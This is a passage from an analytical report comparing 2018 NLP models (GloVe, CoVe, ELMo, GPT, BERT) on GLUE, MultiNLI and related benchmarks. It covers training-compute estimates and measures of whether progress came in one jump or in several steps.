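| SWAG | LSTM to ESIM (43.1 to 51.9; 51.4 to 59.1) | 8.8 | 7.7 | 15% | 16% |
| SQuAD (F1) | BiDAF to DocQA (77.8 to 80.6; 82.7 to 84.4) | 2.9 | 1.6 | 13% | 10% |

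Only SQuAD shows a clear decline, and it is small. On MultiNLI and SWAG, the better network removed about the same share of errors with either kind of vector. This makes sense because ELMo processes each sentence separately. Its vectors for a premise contain no information about the hypothesis, so the task-specific network still has to compare the two.

Attention helped on some GLUE tasks and hurt on others, so the average score stayed at 63.9 with GloVe and rose only from 66.4 to 66.5 with ELMo. Scores improved on MultiNLI but fell on tasks such as rating sentence similarity, where the correlation dropped from 66.0 to 59.3 with GloVe. The sentence similarity dataset has only about 7,000 training examples, which may be too few to train the extra layers.

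Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier on the average of each sentence's GloVe vectors, without a BiLSTM. It scored 56.0% on MultiNLI, 14.3 points below the BiLSTM, and did no better than guessing on CoLA, where word order is essential. But it beat the BiLSTM on the two small datasets MRPC (73.4% to 69.3%) and RTE (54.1% to 52.8%). An untrained, random BiLSTM on top of ELMo's word layer also did surprisingly well on GLUE. Arora and colleagues' results suggest that contextual vectors are most worth the extra computation for ambiguous words and complex sentences.

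Task-specific networks became much less valuable only with the arrival of fine-tuned transformers. On SWAG, GPT beat ESIM with ELMo by 18.8 points, although it had no layers designed for comparing two texts. On MultiNLI, Peters, Ruder and Smith found that a task-specific network on frozen BERT features did no better than plain fine-tuning. On HellaSwag, a frozen BERT with a new LSTM on top scored 4.3 points lower than a fine-tuned BERT.

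These transformers did not need the extra networks largely because their attention layers already compare the two texts. Additional layers can still help a lot when a pretrained transformer lacks something the task needs, as the BiLSTM added on top of the left-to-right version of BERT did on SQuAD.

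## GLUE in 2018, from word vectors to BERT

BERT's gains on SQuAD and SWAG are hard to compare because SWAG was so new. GLUE allows a more even comparison, since researchers ran models ranging from averaged word vectors to BERT on the same nine tasks in 2018. The average score rose from 58.9 to 80.5, but a few small tasks account for much of that rise. About a sixth of BERT's lead over GPT comes from a task on which BERT gave the same answer every time.

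### Nine tasks and one average

Wang and colleagues built GLUE from existing datasets. Seven of the nine tasks involve pairs of sentences.

| Task | What the system has to decide | Training examples | Test examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 1,000 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Is the sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,000 | 1,800 | Accuracy |
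| MRPC | Do two sentences from the news mean the same? | 3,700 | 1,700 | Accuracy and F1 |
| QQP | Are two questions from the website Quora equivalent? | 364,000 | 391,000 | Accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | 1,400 | Two correlations |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction? | 393,000 | 20,000 | Accuracy on two test sets |
| QNLI | Does a sentence from Wikipedia answer the question? | 105,000 | 5,400 | Accuracy |
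| RTE | Does the first text entail the second? | 2,500 | 3,000 | Accuracy |
| WNLI | Which noun does a pronoun refer to? | 634 | 146 | Accuracy |

*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a harder successor to GLUE, gives an example from RTE. The text reports that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer. The second sentence is "Christopher Reeve had an accident." He did have one, but the text doesn't mention it, so the correct answer is "not entailment". WNLI uses the same kind of question to test pronouns. If Mark told Pete many lies and "he should have been more truthful", the system has to accept "Mark should have been more truthful" and reject the same sentence about Pete.

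Researchers didn't get the test labels. They uploaded their predictions to GLUE's website, at most twice a day, and the site returned the scores. This made it hard to tune a system on the test set by trial and error. For CoLA, QQP, MultiNLI and WNLI, the test labels had never been public.

The GLUE score is the average of the nine task scores. If a task has two metrics, the site averages those first, so BERT's 85.4% accuracy and 89.3 F1 on MRPC count as 87.4. Every task has the same weight regardless of its size, so one WNLI pair affects the average as much as about 2,700 QQP pairs.

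CoLA's metric also behaves differently from accuracy. If $TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that the system labels correctly, $FP$ is the number of ungrammatical sentences it accepts and $FN$ the number of grammatical ones it rejects, the Matthews correlation is

$$\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Suppose 70 of 100 sentences are grammatical, and a system correctly accepts 60 of them and correctly rejects 15 of the other 30. Its accuracy is 75%, only 5 points higher than if it accepted everything. Its Matthews correlation is 0.38, while accepting everything counts as zero. GLUE multiplies the correlation by 100, so a modest improvement in judging grammar can raise the CoLA score by tens of points.

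### From averaged GloVe to BERT

Wang and colleagues tested several sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a single list of numbers. They froze each encoder and trained only a classifier on top. The simplest encoder averages the GloVe vectors of a sentence's words. Skip-Thought was trained to generate the sentences before and after a given sentence in a book. InferSent is a BiLSTM trained on the labelled entailment pairs in SNLI and MultiNLI. GenSen was trained on those pairs, on Skip-Thought's task, and on predicting the grammatical structure of sentences.

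The GLUE baselines included BiLSTMs trained separately on each task, with GloVe, CoVe or ELMo as input, and versions that shared one BiLSTM across all nine tasks.

| System | GLUE average |
|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe | 58.9 |
| Skip-Thought | 61.3 |
| InferSent | 63.9 |
| BiLSTM with GloVe | 63.9 |
| BiLSTM with GloVe and CoVe | 64.0 |
| GenSen | 66.2 |
| BiLSTM with ELMo | 66.4 |
| Best multi-task model with ELMo | 70.0 |
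| GPT | 72.8 |
| BERT, larger version | 80.5 |

Replacing the average of the GloVe vectors with a BiLSTM added 5.0 points, twice the gain from then replacing GloVe with ELMo. About two thirds of the 5.0 points came from CoLA and MultiNLI.

GenSen came within 0.2 points of the BiLSTM with ELMo overall. ELMo led by 27.3 points on CoLA, but GenSen averaged 3.1 points higher on the other eight tasks. GenSen had the advantage of training on labelled entailment pairs before it was applied to the smaller tasks. Sharing a network across tasks helped the ELMo model in a similar way. The best multi-task model gained 19 points on STS-B, 9 on RTE and 7 on MRPC over the same design trained on each task separately, but lost 2 to 3 points on QQP and MultiNLI, which have plenty of their own training data.

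### What happened to CoVe's advantage?

In McCann and colleagues' own experiments, the largest version of CoVe improved on GloVe on all seven datasets. On GLUE its advantage is 0.1 points, which seems to come from rounding, since averaging the published task scores gives 64.0 for both systems.

CoVe raised SST-2 by 2.6 points, almost exactly the 2.7 that McCann and colleagues had found, and MRPC by about 3. But it lowered MultiNLI by 5.9 points, which cancelled the gains.

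The choice of tasks is one reason for the weaker average. Five of the seven datasets McCann and colleagues used involve classifying single texts, whereas only two GLUE tasks do. CoVe had barely improved results on SNLI, the only one of the seven that involves classifying pairs of sentences. McCann and colleagues' network also compared the two sentences word by word, while the BiLSTM in GLUE encoded them separately.

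Neither difference explains why CoVe hurt performance on MultiNLI. The training procedure is a more likely cause, because Wang and colleagues used the same settings for every task and every kind of input. When they trained on all nine tasks together, GloVe and CoVe both scored 65.4% on MultiNLI's matched set. In their later comparison of pretraining tasks, translation pretraining neither helped nor hurt entailment much, with translation encoders scoring 73.5% and 74.1% on MultiNLI, against 73.9% for a random encoder.

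### The gains by task

The table uses GLUE's own averages for tasks with two metrics or two test sets. The GPT scores come from Devlin et al. and Phang et al.

| Task | BiLSTM, GloVe | BiLSTM, CoVe | BiLSTM, ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 15.7 | 14.5 | 35.0 | 45.4 | 60.5 |
| SST-2 | 85.9 | 88.5 | 90.2 | 91.3 | 94.9 |
| MRPC | 74.4 | 77.4 | 74.9 | 79.0 | 87.4 |
| QQP | 71.6 | 71.4 | 75.7 | 79.4 | 80.7 |
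| STS-B | 64.4 | 65.7 | 62.1 | 81.0 | 87.1 |
| MultiNLI | 70.6 | 64.7 | 73.2 | 81.8 | 86.3 |
| QNLI | 75.7 | 75.4 | 71.7 | 87.4 | 92.7 |
| RTE | 52.8 | 53.5 | 50.1 | 56.0 | 70.1 |

Scores on CoLA rose at every stage except CoVe and accounted for 30% of the increase in the GLUE average between the BiLSTM with GloVe and BERT. Of the 2.5 points that ELMo added to the average, 2.1 came from CoLA, and the gains and losses on the other tasks nearly cancelled out.

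RTE scores barely improved before BERT. The task has two labels, so the earlier scores of 50% to 56% are little better than guessing. The small training set was a large part of the problem, since GPT almost matched BERT's score when Phang and colleagues trained it on another labelled task before RTE. But the same extra step also raised BERT's score, to 80.1%, so BERT's lead wasn't only due to learning from few examples.

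On MultiNLI and QNLI, ELMo brought a small gain or a loss, GPT brought a large gain, and BERT added another 5 points. On CoLA, SST-2 and QQP, the largest gain came with the step from GloVe to ELMo. On STS-B, MultiNLI and QNLI, it came with the step from ELMo to GPT. The step from GPT to BERT brought the largest gain only on MRPC and RTE, which each have fewer than 4,000 training examples.

This division probably overstates GPT's contribution on some tasks, because the BiLSTM with ELMo scored well below the best systems of the time. On MultiNLI, for example, it was 7 points behind the ensemble of stochastic answer networks.

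### Why the averages are hard to compare

Devlin and colleagues list the best result on each task before GPT. These average 74.0, compared with 75.1 for GPT on the same scale. By this measure, GPT improved on earlier work by 1.1 points and BERT improved on GPT by 7.0. The comparison puts GPT at a disadvantage, since the earlier results came from seven different systems and GPT used a single method for every task. But it gives a better idea than the untuned baselines of what was already possible in early 2018.

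Devlin and colleagues calculate their GLUE average differently from the official one. They leave out WNLI, count only one metric for tasks that have two, and in effect treat MultiNLI's two test sets as separate tasks. Their averages of 75.1 for GPT and 82.1 for BERT therefore can't be compared directly with the official 72.8 and 80.5.

WNLI has only 146 test pairs, but it added to BERT's official lead over GPT. Some of its development sentences also occur in the training data with the opposite label, so a network that memorises the training set does worse than chance on them. In 2018 no system beat the 65.1% accuracy of always answering "not entailment". Devlin and colleagues submitted that answer for every pair. Radford and colleagues evidently did not, because their average of 72.8 and their other eight scores imply about 53% on WNLI. Phang and colleagues calculated that GPT would have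 averaged 74.1 with the constant answer, which would reduce BERT's lead from 7.7 points to 6.4.

Together, WNLI, CoLA and RTE account for 59% of the official 7.7 points. On the other six tasks BERT's average lead was 4.9 points.

Wang and colleagues replaced the first release of QNLI during the year because a flaw allowed systems to solve an easier problem than the intended one. On the first release, the BiLSTM scored higher with ELMo (69.4%) than with GloVe (60.8%), but on the second it scored lower with ELMo (71.7%) than with GloVe (75.7%). ELMo's lead over GloVe on the overall average accordingly fell from 4.2 points in an early version of the leaderboard to 2.5 in the final paper. The GPT and BERT scores changed less, with GPT falling from 88.1% to 87.4% and BERT rising from 91.1% to 92.7%.

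The best system before GPT also has two reported averages, 68.9 in Radford and colleagues' paper and 70.0 in the final GLUE paper. They belong to different versions of a multi-task BiLSTM with ELMo and attention. The early leaderboard entry scored 18.9 on CoLA, and the version in the final paper scored 33.6. That difference raised the average by 1.6 points, but slightly lower scores on other tasks reduced the total improvement to 1.1. GPT thus beat the record of June 2018 by 3.9 points and the later version of the BiLSTM by 2.8.

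Small differences in the GLUE average mean little. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BERT five times for their comparison of pretraining tasks, the average had a standard deviation of 0.5.

### The human estimate

Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured how well people do on GLUE. They took 500 test examples from each task (145 for WNLI) and had five crowdworkers label each one. The workers, who weren't experts, read short instructions and practised on 20 examples per task. Their majority answers averaged 87.1, 6.6 points above BERT.

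| Task | People | BERT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 60.5 | 5.9 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 2.9 |
| MRPC | 83.6 | 87.4 | −3.8 |
| QQP | 70.0 | 80.7 | −10.8 |
| STS-B | 92.7 | 87.1 | 5.6 |
| MultiNLI | 92.4 | 86.3 | 6.1 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | −1.5 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 70.1 | 23.5 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 30.8 |

RTE and WNLI account for over 90% of the human lead. On the other seven tasks, people were ahead by an average of 0.6 points.

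Nangia and Bowman call their estimate conservative, with good reason. Linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 on CoLA, 4.9 points more than the crowdworkers. Nangia and Bowman also found it hard to write instructions for QQP that matched the dataset's labels, while BERT could learn those labels from 364,000 examples. When they kept only the test examples on which all five workers agreed, the human average rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, widening the gap to 10.2 points.

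BERT needed far more labelled data than the crowdworkers, but not more than earlier systems. With at most 500 training examples per task, the larger version averaged 68.5, higher than the BiLSTM with ELMo had scored with all the data. How much less data BERT needed varied by task. With 500 examples, it reached 85.7% on QNLI, perhaps because both QNLI's sentences and much of BERT's pretraining text come from Wikipedia. On MultiNLI it reached only 61.8%, well below the BiLSTM with GloVe trained on the full set.

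Systems passed the human estimate within weeks of its publication. The record was 83.9 on 24 May 2019, and by early July, about nine months after BERT, XLNet had reached 88.4. Much of the final advance came from WNLI, where researchers had found a way to generate more training examples and raised the best score to 90.4%. If XLNet's average includes that score, the old method of giving every WNLI example the same answer would have lowered the average to about 85.6, below the human estimate.

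GLUE also has a diagnostic set of hand-written entailment pairs, which doesn't count towards the average. It tests specific points of meaning and logic, such as whether never having seen a hummingbird "not flying" means never having seen a hummingbird. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the best of the original baselines scored 28. According to the SuperGLUE paper by Wang and colleagues, systems had reached only 42 by mid-2019, though they had already passed people on the main average. Human annotators scored 80 on the diagnostic set.

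## Training text and computation behind each step

GLUE scores rose from GloVe to GPT and then to BERT, even though GPT and BERT were pretrained on far less text than GloVe. The best-known set of GloVe vectors was trained on 840 billion words of web text, GPT on about 800 million words and BERT on 3.3 billion. The computation per word grew, as did the share of the final network that was pretrained. More computation explains only part of the rise in scores, since a small version of BERT beat ELMo on GLUE with less than half of ELMo's computation.

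### Text, weights and operations

*ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) counts the arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to pretrain ELMo, GPT and BERT. The table gives operations in units of $10^{18}$, or a billion billion. The last column uses one simple rule, explained below, for every method except word2vec and GloVe.

| Method | Words of text | Passes | Weights transferred | Hardware and time | Operations, published | Operations, estimated |
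|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 100 billion | – | 300 per word | – | – | 0.01 |
| GloVe | 840 billion | 1, to count word pairs | 300 per word | – | – | – |
| CoVe | 190 million (estimate) | – | 3.6 million (estimate) | – | – | 0.003 per pass |
| ULMFiT | 103 million | – | 20–28 million (estimate), plus word vectors | – | – | 0.01 per pass |
| ELMo | 800 million | 10 | 96 million | 3 GPUs, 14 days | 3.3 | 3.1 |
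| GPT | 800 million | 100 | 117 million | 8 GPUs, 25–30 days | 40 or 83 | 37 |
| BERT, smaller version | 3.3 billion | 40 (published) or 13 (estimate) | 110 million | 16 TPU chips, 4 days | 64 | 19–58 |
| BERT, larger version | 3.3 billion | 40 (published) or 13 (estimate) | 340 million | 64 TPU chips, 4 days | 190 | 58–178 |

The word2vec row is for the public Google News vectors that Kim used. TPUs are Google's own processors for neural networks.

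The weight counts for CoVe and ULMFiT follow from their layer sizes. An LSTM layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ units has about $4m(n+m)$ weights. CoVe's first layer has 300 inputs and 300 units in each direction, which gives 2 × 720,000 weights. Its second layer has 600 inputs, which gives 2 × 1,080,000, for a total of 3.6 million. ULMFiT's three layers of 1,150 units have 28 million weights, or 20 million if the top layer has only 400 units to match the size of a word vector, as is common in language models of this type. The operation counts for both methods leave out layers that are discarded after pretraining, such as CoVe's decoder, so the true totals are higher.

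### One estimate in full: BERT

The rule is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens processed and by the operations per weight and token. When a network processes a token, each weight requires about one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights. Clark and colleagues assume that this takes another 2 operations, for a total of 4. Many other researchers count 4 operations for the backward pass, for a total of 6. The estimates here use 4, to match Clark and colleagues.

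For BERT, the uncertain part is the number of tokens. Devlin and colleagues trained for a million steps with 256 sequences each. If every sequence had 512 tokens, BERT processed 131 billion tokens, which is the basis for the published figure of 40 passes. But the sequences had only 128 tokens for the first 90% of the steps. With 256 sequences in every step, the total would be

$$900{,}000\times256\times128+100{,}000\times256\times512\approx 42.6\text{ billion}$$

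This is about 13 passes through the text, if each token counts as one word. The larger BERT's training then took

$$4\times(340\times10^{6})\times(42.6\times10^{9})\approx 58\times10^{18}$$

operations, and the smaller one's took 19 × 10¹⁸. Clark and colleagues list 190 and 64, close to what the rule gives for full-length sequences throughout. Their figure for the larger BERT may therefore be about three times too high. The figure for the smaller BERT describes Clark and colleagues' own training run.

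GPT's total is uncertain too. Radford and colleagues report 100 passes through the text, or about 80 billion words, while Devlin and colleagues describe a million steps of 32,000 words, or 32 billion. OpenAI estimated 83 × 10¹⁸ operations, based on 8 GPUs running for 30 days at a third of their maximum speed. Clark and colleagues give less than half that, 40 × 10¹⁸, but they list 25 days of training and count 4 operations per weight instead of 6. These two differences alone would reduce OpenAI's estimate to 46 × 10¹⁸.

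Depending on which token counts are right, the smaller BERT used between half and four times as much computation as GPT, so its higher scores are weak evidence that extra computation helps.

### What grew instead of text

Word2vec needed little computation per word. If its skip-gram model predicts five neighbours on each side and draws five random words for each real pair, each word needs 10 × 6 = 60 dot products. With 300 entries per vector and about 6 operations per entry, including the updates to both vectors, the total is about 108,000 operations per word. CBOW, which produced the Google News vectors, needs fewer. ELMo used about 410 million operations per word, nearly 4,000 times as many as skip-gram.

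Computation per word then changed little until the larger BERT. GPT used about 500 million operations per word, the smaller BERT about the same per token, and the larger BERT about 1.4 billion per token. GPT's total was 12 times ELMo's, mainly because GPT made 100 passes through a corpus of similar size, while ELMo made 10. Counting repeated passes, GPT processed about 80 billion words, slightly fewer than the 100 billion in word2vec's corpus, but used thousands of times as much computation on each word.

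Pretraining also supplied more of the final network. The next table includes only the weights that combine or transform word vectors, not the word layer. The first three rows are based on an assumed task-specific network of 2.6 million weights, the size of BiDAF.

| Method | Pretrained weights | Weights trained from scratch | Share pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec or GloVe | 0 | 2.6 million | 0% |
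| CoVe | 3.6 million | 2.6 million | 58% |
| ELMo | 76 million | 2.6 million | 97% |
| ULMFiT | 20–28 million | 60,000–173,000 | over 99% |
| GPT, on SNLI | 85 million | 4,608 | over 99.9% |
| BERT, larger version, on SQuAD | 302 million | 2,048 | over 99.9% |

By this measure, ELMo was already close to GPT. But the remaining 3% mattered a lot because it included the layers for comparing two texts, which GPT and BERT did not need.

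Most of the computation also moved into pretraining, which only one group has to run. OpenAI described GPT's month of pretraining as expensive but released the model so that others could skip it. Devlin and colleagues reported that each of their results could be reproduced from the released BERT model in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU.

### Did ULMFiT use a hundredth of CoVe's data?

Howard and Ruder state that ULMFiT beat CoVe despite pretraining on less than a hundredth as much data. However, their comparison measures ULMFiT's Wikipedia text and CoVe's 7 million sentence pairs in different units.

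ELMo's corpus has about 800 million words in 30 million sentences, which gives a rough average of 27 words per sentence. At that length, CoVe's 7 million English sentences contain about 190 million words, and the German translations bring the total to perhaps 370 million. ULMFiT's 103 million words are about half of CoVe's English text, or more than a quarter of the text in both languages. The statement would be true of word counts only if each sentence pair averaged almost 1,500 words.

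Howard and Ruder may have compared sentence pairs with articles. Their corpus has 28,595 articles, and 7 million is 245 times as many.

Their statement would be true if the text used to train CoVe's input vectors were counted too. McCann and colleagues gave their translation encoder GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words, about 8,000 times as much text as ULMFiT used. But ULMFiT's advantage would then come from not needing GloVe, and would have little to do with translation as a training task.

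### Does computation explain the GLUE scores?

ELECTRA, a later pretraining method, learns from every token, whereas BERT learns from only 15% of them. A small masked language model first fills hidden positions with plausible words, for example changing "The hotel was full" to "The restaurant was full". A larger network then classifies each token as original or replaced, and only this network is kept for fine-tuning.

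To show training efficiency, Clark and colleagues compared models' GLUE scores with the number of operations used to train them. Their average GLUE score isn't comparable with the official scores because it is based on development data, leaves out WNLI, and uses accuracy instead of F1 for paraphrase tasks.

| Model | Operations ($10^{18}$) | Weights | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 3.3 | 96 million | 71.2 |
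| GPT | 40 | 117 million | 78.8 |
| BERT, very small | 1.4 | 14 million | 75.1 |
| BERT, smaller version | 64 | 110 million | 82.2 |
| BERT, larger version | 190 | 335 million | 84.0 |
| ELECTRA, very small, 6 hours of training | 0.09 | 14 million | 74.1 |
| ELECTRA, very small, 4 days of training | 1.4 | 14 million | 79.9 |
| ELECTRA, size of the smaller BERT | 64 | 110 million | 85.1 |

Computation alone did not determine the score. ELMo scored 3.9 points lower than the very small BERT despite using more than twice the computation, and the very small ELECTRA beat GPT with about a thirtieth of GPT's computation.

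The BERT models give a rough idea of how much computation contributed. From the very small BERT to the smaller standard version, computation rose 46-fold and the score rose by 7.1 points, or 4.3 points for each tenfold increase in computation. Extending this trend to the larger standard version predicts a score of 84.2, almost exactly its actual score, although the operation count for that model may be too high.

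GPT used 12 times as much computation as ELMo, which would add 4.6 points on this trend. GPT scored 7.6 points higher, leaving 3.0 points for other causes. The smaller BERT gained another 3.4 points over GPT, of which the extra computation would account for 0.9, leaving 2.5. Over the two steps, computation would account for 5.5 of the 11.0 points gained, or half.

The split between the two steps is less certain than the total. If GPT processed only 32 billion words, the gain that computation doesn't explain rises to about 4.8 points for GPT over ELMo and falls to about 0.7 for BERT over GPT. Clark and colleagues trained their very small BERT with 2019 methods, such as new masks for every pass. It might have scored lower with 2018 methods, which would make the trend steeper, and computation would then explain more of the gains.

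Additional computation later brought smaller gains. Training RoBERTa five times as long raised its score only from 87.9 to 88.9. The longer run used 17 times as many operations as Clark and colleagues list for the larger BERT.

BERT's lead over GPT is more impressive because BERT learns to predict only a small share of the tokens in each text. Clark and colleagues trained a masked model that predicted every token, with replacement tokens instead of mask symbols in its input. It scored 84.3, compared with 82.2 for BERT and 85.0 for ELECTRA, so learning from all tokens seems to explain most of ELECTRA's advantage over BERT. Replacing the mask symbols without learning from more tokens added only 0.2 points.

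### How much computation did the transformer save?

Another way to measure better methods is by how much computation they save. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with data from the research group Epoch AI on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They start from a formula that predicts a model's error at next-word prediction, $L$, from its number of weights $N$ and its training tokens $D$:

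$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the error that no model can avoid, and the other constants come from fitting the data. To represent better methods, the formula treats each later model as if it had more weights and data than it does, by a factor that grows at a constant rate each year. The best fit implies that the computation needed for a given error halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Even so, more computation contributed more to progress than better methods did.

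If the necessary computation halved every 8.4 months (the more exact estimate), it would have fallen by a factor of about 140 between word2vec and BERT, but by a factor of only 1.4 in the four months between ELMo and GPT. This rate is an average, and the formula assumes smooth progress, so it can't show whether the transformer caused a jump.

Gundlach and colleagues did test that step, and the transformer's saving grew with the size of the training run. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the avoidable error falls as $aC^{-p}$ for an LSTM trained with computation $C$ and as $bC^{-q}$ for a transformer, with $q$ larger than $p$. The transformer then matches the LSTM with $f$ times less computation, where

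$$f=\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/q}C^{\,1-p/q}$$

If $p$ is 70% of $q$, for example, every tenfold increase in computation doubles the saving. Most other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, including later refinements of the transformer, saved about the same proportion at every size. In their extrapolation to 2023, better methods together reduce the computation needed by a factor of 3,360, and the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352.

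These are large extrapolations from small models, but other estimates for the period of ELMo and GPT are similar. Gundlach and colleagues cite a factor of 60 from Ho and colleagues, and a factor of 20 to 50 from a 2025 paper by Sanderson and colleagues for training runs of about 10 × 10¹⁸ operations. ELMo's training run used fewer operations than that, and GPT's used more.

A saving of this size should have given GPT a bigger lead over ELMo. On the BERT trend, a factor of 20 to 50 corresponds to 5.6 to 7.3 GLUE points, and GPT's extra computation adds another 4.6. The total would be 10 to 12 points, but GPT led by only 7.6. Better next-word prediction evidently carried over only partly to GLUE, perhaps because ELMo could use the words on both sides of a given word, while GPT could use only those before it.

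The transformer would have helped less at the scale of earlier methods. One pass of ULMFiT's pretraining took roughly 10¹⁶ operations, which is at the low end of the range Gundlach and colleagues tested, where the transformer saved the least computation.

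## Measuring whether progress came in one jump or several steps

If progress came in one large jump with BERT, benchmark records should have risen slowly until October 2018, and BERT's gains should be much larger than any earlier gain on most benchmarks and under any reasonable measure. If progress came in several steps, BERT's gains should be about the same size as earlier ones, and its scores should be close to those expected from the earlier rate of progress. A third possibility is that progress sped up during 2018, with ELMo, GPT and BERT as separate steps a few months apart.

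BERT was the largest step on GLUE by every measure, but which step was largest on MultiNLI depends on the measure and on whether BERT counts as one step or two.

### Log-odds and years of progress

Percentage points, relative error reduction and the share of the gap closed require only subtraction and division. In a series of scores, each step's share of the gap should be calculated from the score just before it. If every step used the same starting score, the shares would rank the steps as percentage points do.

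The fourth measure is the change in log-odds. The odds of a correct answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so 80% accuracy means odds of 4 to 1. If accuracy rises from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the change is

$$\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}-\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}$$

Multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 1.5 always adds 0.41 to the log-odds. Starting from 50%, this raises accuracy by 10 points, to 60%. Starting from 90%, it raises accuracy by 3.1 points, to 93.1%. Gains near the ceiling therefore count for more in log-odds than in percentage points, but for less than in relative error reduction.

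The fifth measure compares a gain with the earlier rate of progress. It comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a project of Katja Grace's research group that asked how common large jumps are in the history of technology. As AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains, the rate $r$ is the average progress per year between an early data point and the one just before the possible jump. If the metric then rises from $x_1$ to $x_2$ between times $t_1$ and $t_2$, the size of the jump in years is

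$$\frac{x_2-x_1}{r}-(t_2-t_1)$$

Suppose a metric has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, or a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100. It calls a jump robust if a researcher also judges it a clear departure from an established trend.

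### The verdicts on MultiNLI and GLUE

The table uses human scores of 92.4 for MultiNLI and 87.1 for GLUE, both from the crowdworker study by Nangia and Bowman. The last column gives the size of each jump in months because all of them are far below a year.

| Step | Points | Errors removed | Gap closed | Log-odds | Months ahead of earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MultiNLI, matched** | | | | | |
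| BiLSTM with GloVe (70.3) to ELMo and attention (76.9) | 6.6 | 22% | 30% | 0.34 | – |
| To three stochastic answer networks (80.6) | 3.7 | 16% | 24% | 0.22 | – |
| To GPT (82.1) | 1.5 | 8% | 13% | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| To the smaller BERT (84.6) | 2.5 | 14% | 24% | 0.18 | −0.4 |
| To the larger BERT (86.7) | 2.1 | 14% | 27% | 0.17 | 3.0 |
| *GPT to the larger BERT, as one step* | 4.6 | 26% | 45% | 0.35 | 2.6 |
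| **GLUE** | | | | | |
| Averaged GloVe (58.9) to BiLSTM (63.9) | 5.0 | 12% | 18% | 0.21 | – |
| To BiLSTM with ELMo (66.4) | 2.5 | 7% | 11% | 0.11 | – |
| To multi-task model with ELMo (70.0) | 3.6 | 11% | 17% | 0.17 | – |
| To GPT (72.8) | 2.8 | 9% | 16% | 0.14 | – |
| To the larger BERT (80.5) | 7.7 | 28% | 54% | 0.43 | – |

On MultiNLI, the step to ELMo and attention gained more points than the step to BERT, but the step to BERT removed a larger share of the remaining errors and closed a larger share of the gap. The two steps are almost equal in log-odds. If the two sizes of BERT are counted as separate steps, the step to ELMo and attention is the largest by all four measures.

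But the first step also combines two changes, attention (which alone gives 74.2%) and ELMo. If both ELMo's step and BERT's are split in this way, none of the six steps on MultiNLI is much larger than the others. In log-odds, they are 0.19, 0.15, 0.22, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.17.

On GLUE, BERT's step is at least 1.5 times as large as any other by every measure. It remains the largest if GPT gets the constant answer on WNLI, which cuts BERT's gain to 6.4 points. (Log-odds are only a rough guide on GLUE, because the average includes correlations.)

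I calculate the months in the last column from dated records. The first three systems in the MultiNLI series all date from about April 2018, so I instead use the earlier record of Williams and colleagues' ESIM, which scored 72.3% in April 2017.

From then until GPT's release in June 2018, the record rose by 9.8 points in 14 months, or 0.7 points a month. BERT added another 4.6 points four months later. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 6.6 months, so BERT was 2.6 months ahead. Progress before BERT had been steady, at 0.73 points a month up to the 2017 competition and 0.69 up to the stochastic answer networks.

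Measured in log-odds, progress continued at roughly the same pace after BERT. Log-odds rose by 0.040 a month from ESIM to GPT, and by 0.039 a month on the development data over the nine months from BERT to RoBERTa.

### Why the rate measure fails on GLUE

GLUE was only six months old when BERT appeared. AI Impacts excludes any point with fewer than two earlier ones, which rules out GPT because all the baselines before it have the same date. BERT narrowly qualifies, but its result depends on which scores are used for the starting baseline and for GPT. The record rose from 68.9 in April 2018 to GPT's 72.8 in June, or 1.95 points a month. At that rate, BERT's gain of 7.7 points would have taken 3.9 months. It took 4, so BERT was almost exactly on trend. Starting from the 70.0 in the final GLUE paper puts BERT 1.5 months ahead. Starting from 68.9 but rescoring GPT as if it had given the constant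 answer on WNLI puts BERT 1.5 months behind.

Dating each baseline to the year its method became available gives a longer but hypothetical history. GloVe came out in October 2014, and a BiLSTM with GloVe scores 63.9. If that score is dated to GloVe's release, scores rose by 8.9 points in the 44 months before GPT, and BERT was almost three years ahead of the trend. However, the BiLSTM was trained in 2018 with 2018 methods. A system from 2014 would probably have scored lower, which would make the earlier rate higher and BERT's lead shorter.

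### The rate measure on SST-2 and SNLI

The SST-2 results span five years. The table below starts with the recursive tensor network's 85.4% in October 2013 and omits Kim's network, which has only one earlier result to compare against.

| Date | System | Score | Earlier rate (points per year) | Gain in months of progress | Months since last record | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Tree-LSTM | 88.0 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6 | −1.6 |
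| July 2016 | Neural semantic encoder | 89.7 | 2.0 | 10.5 | 17 | −6.5 |
| February 2017 | 30 models combined | 90.2 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 7 | −3.2 |
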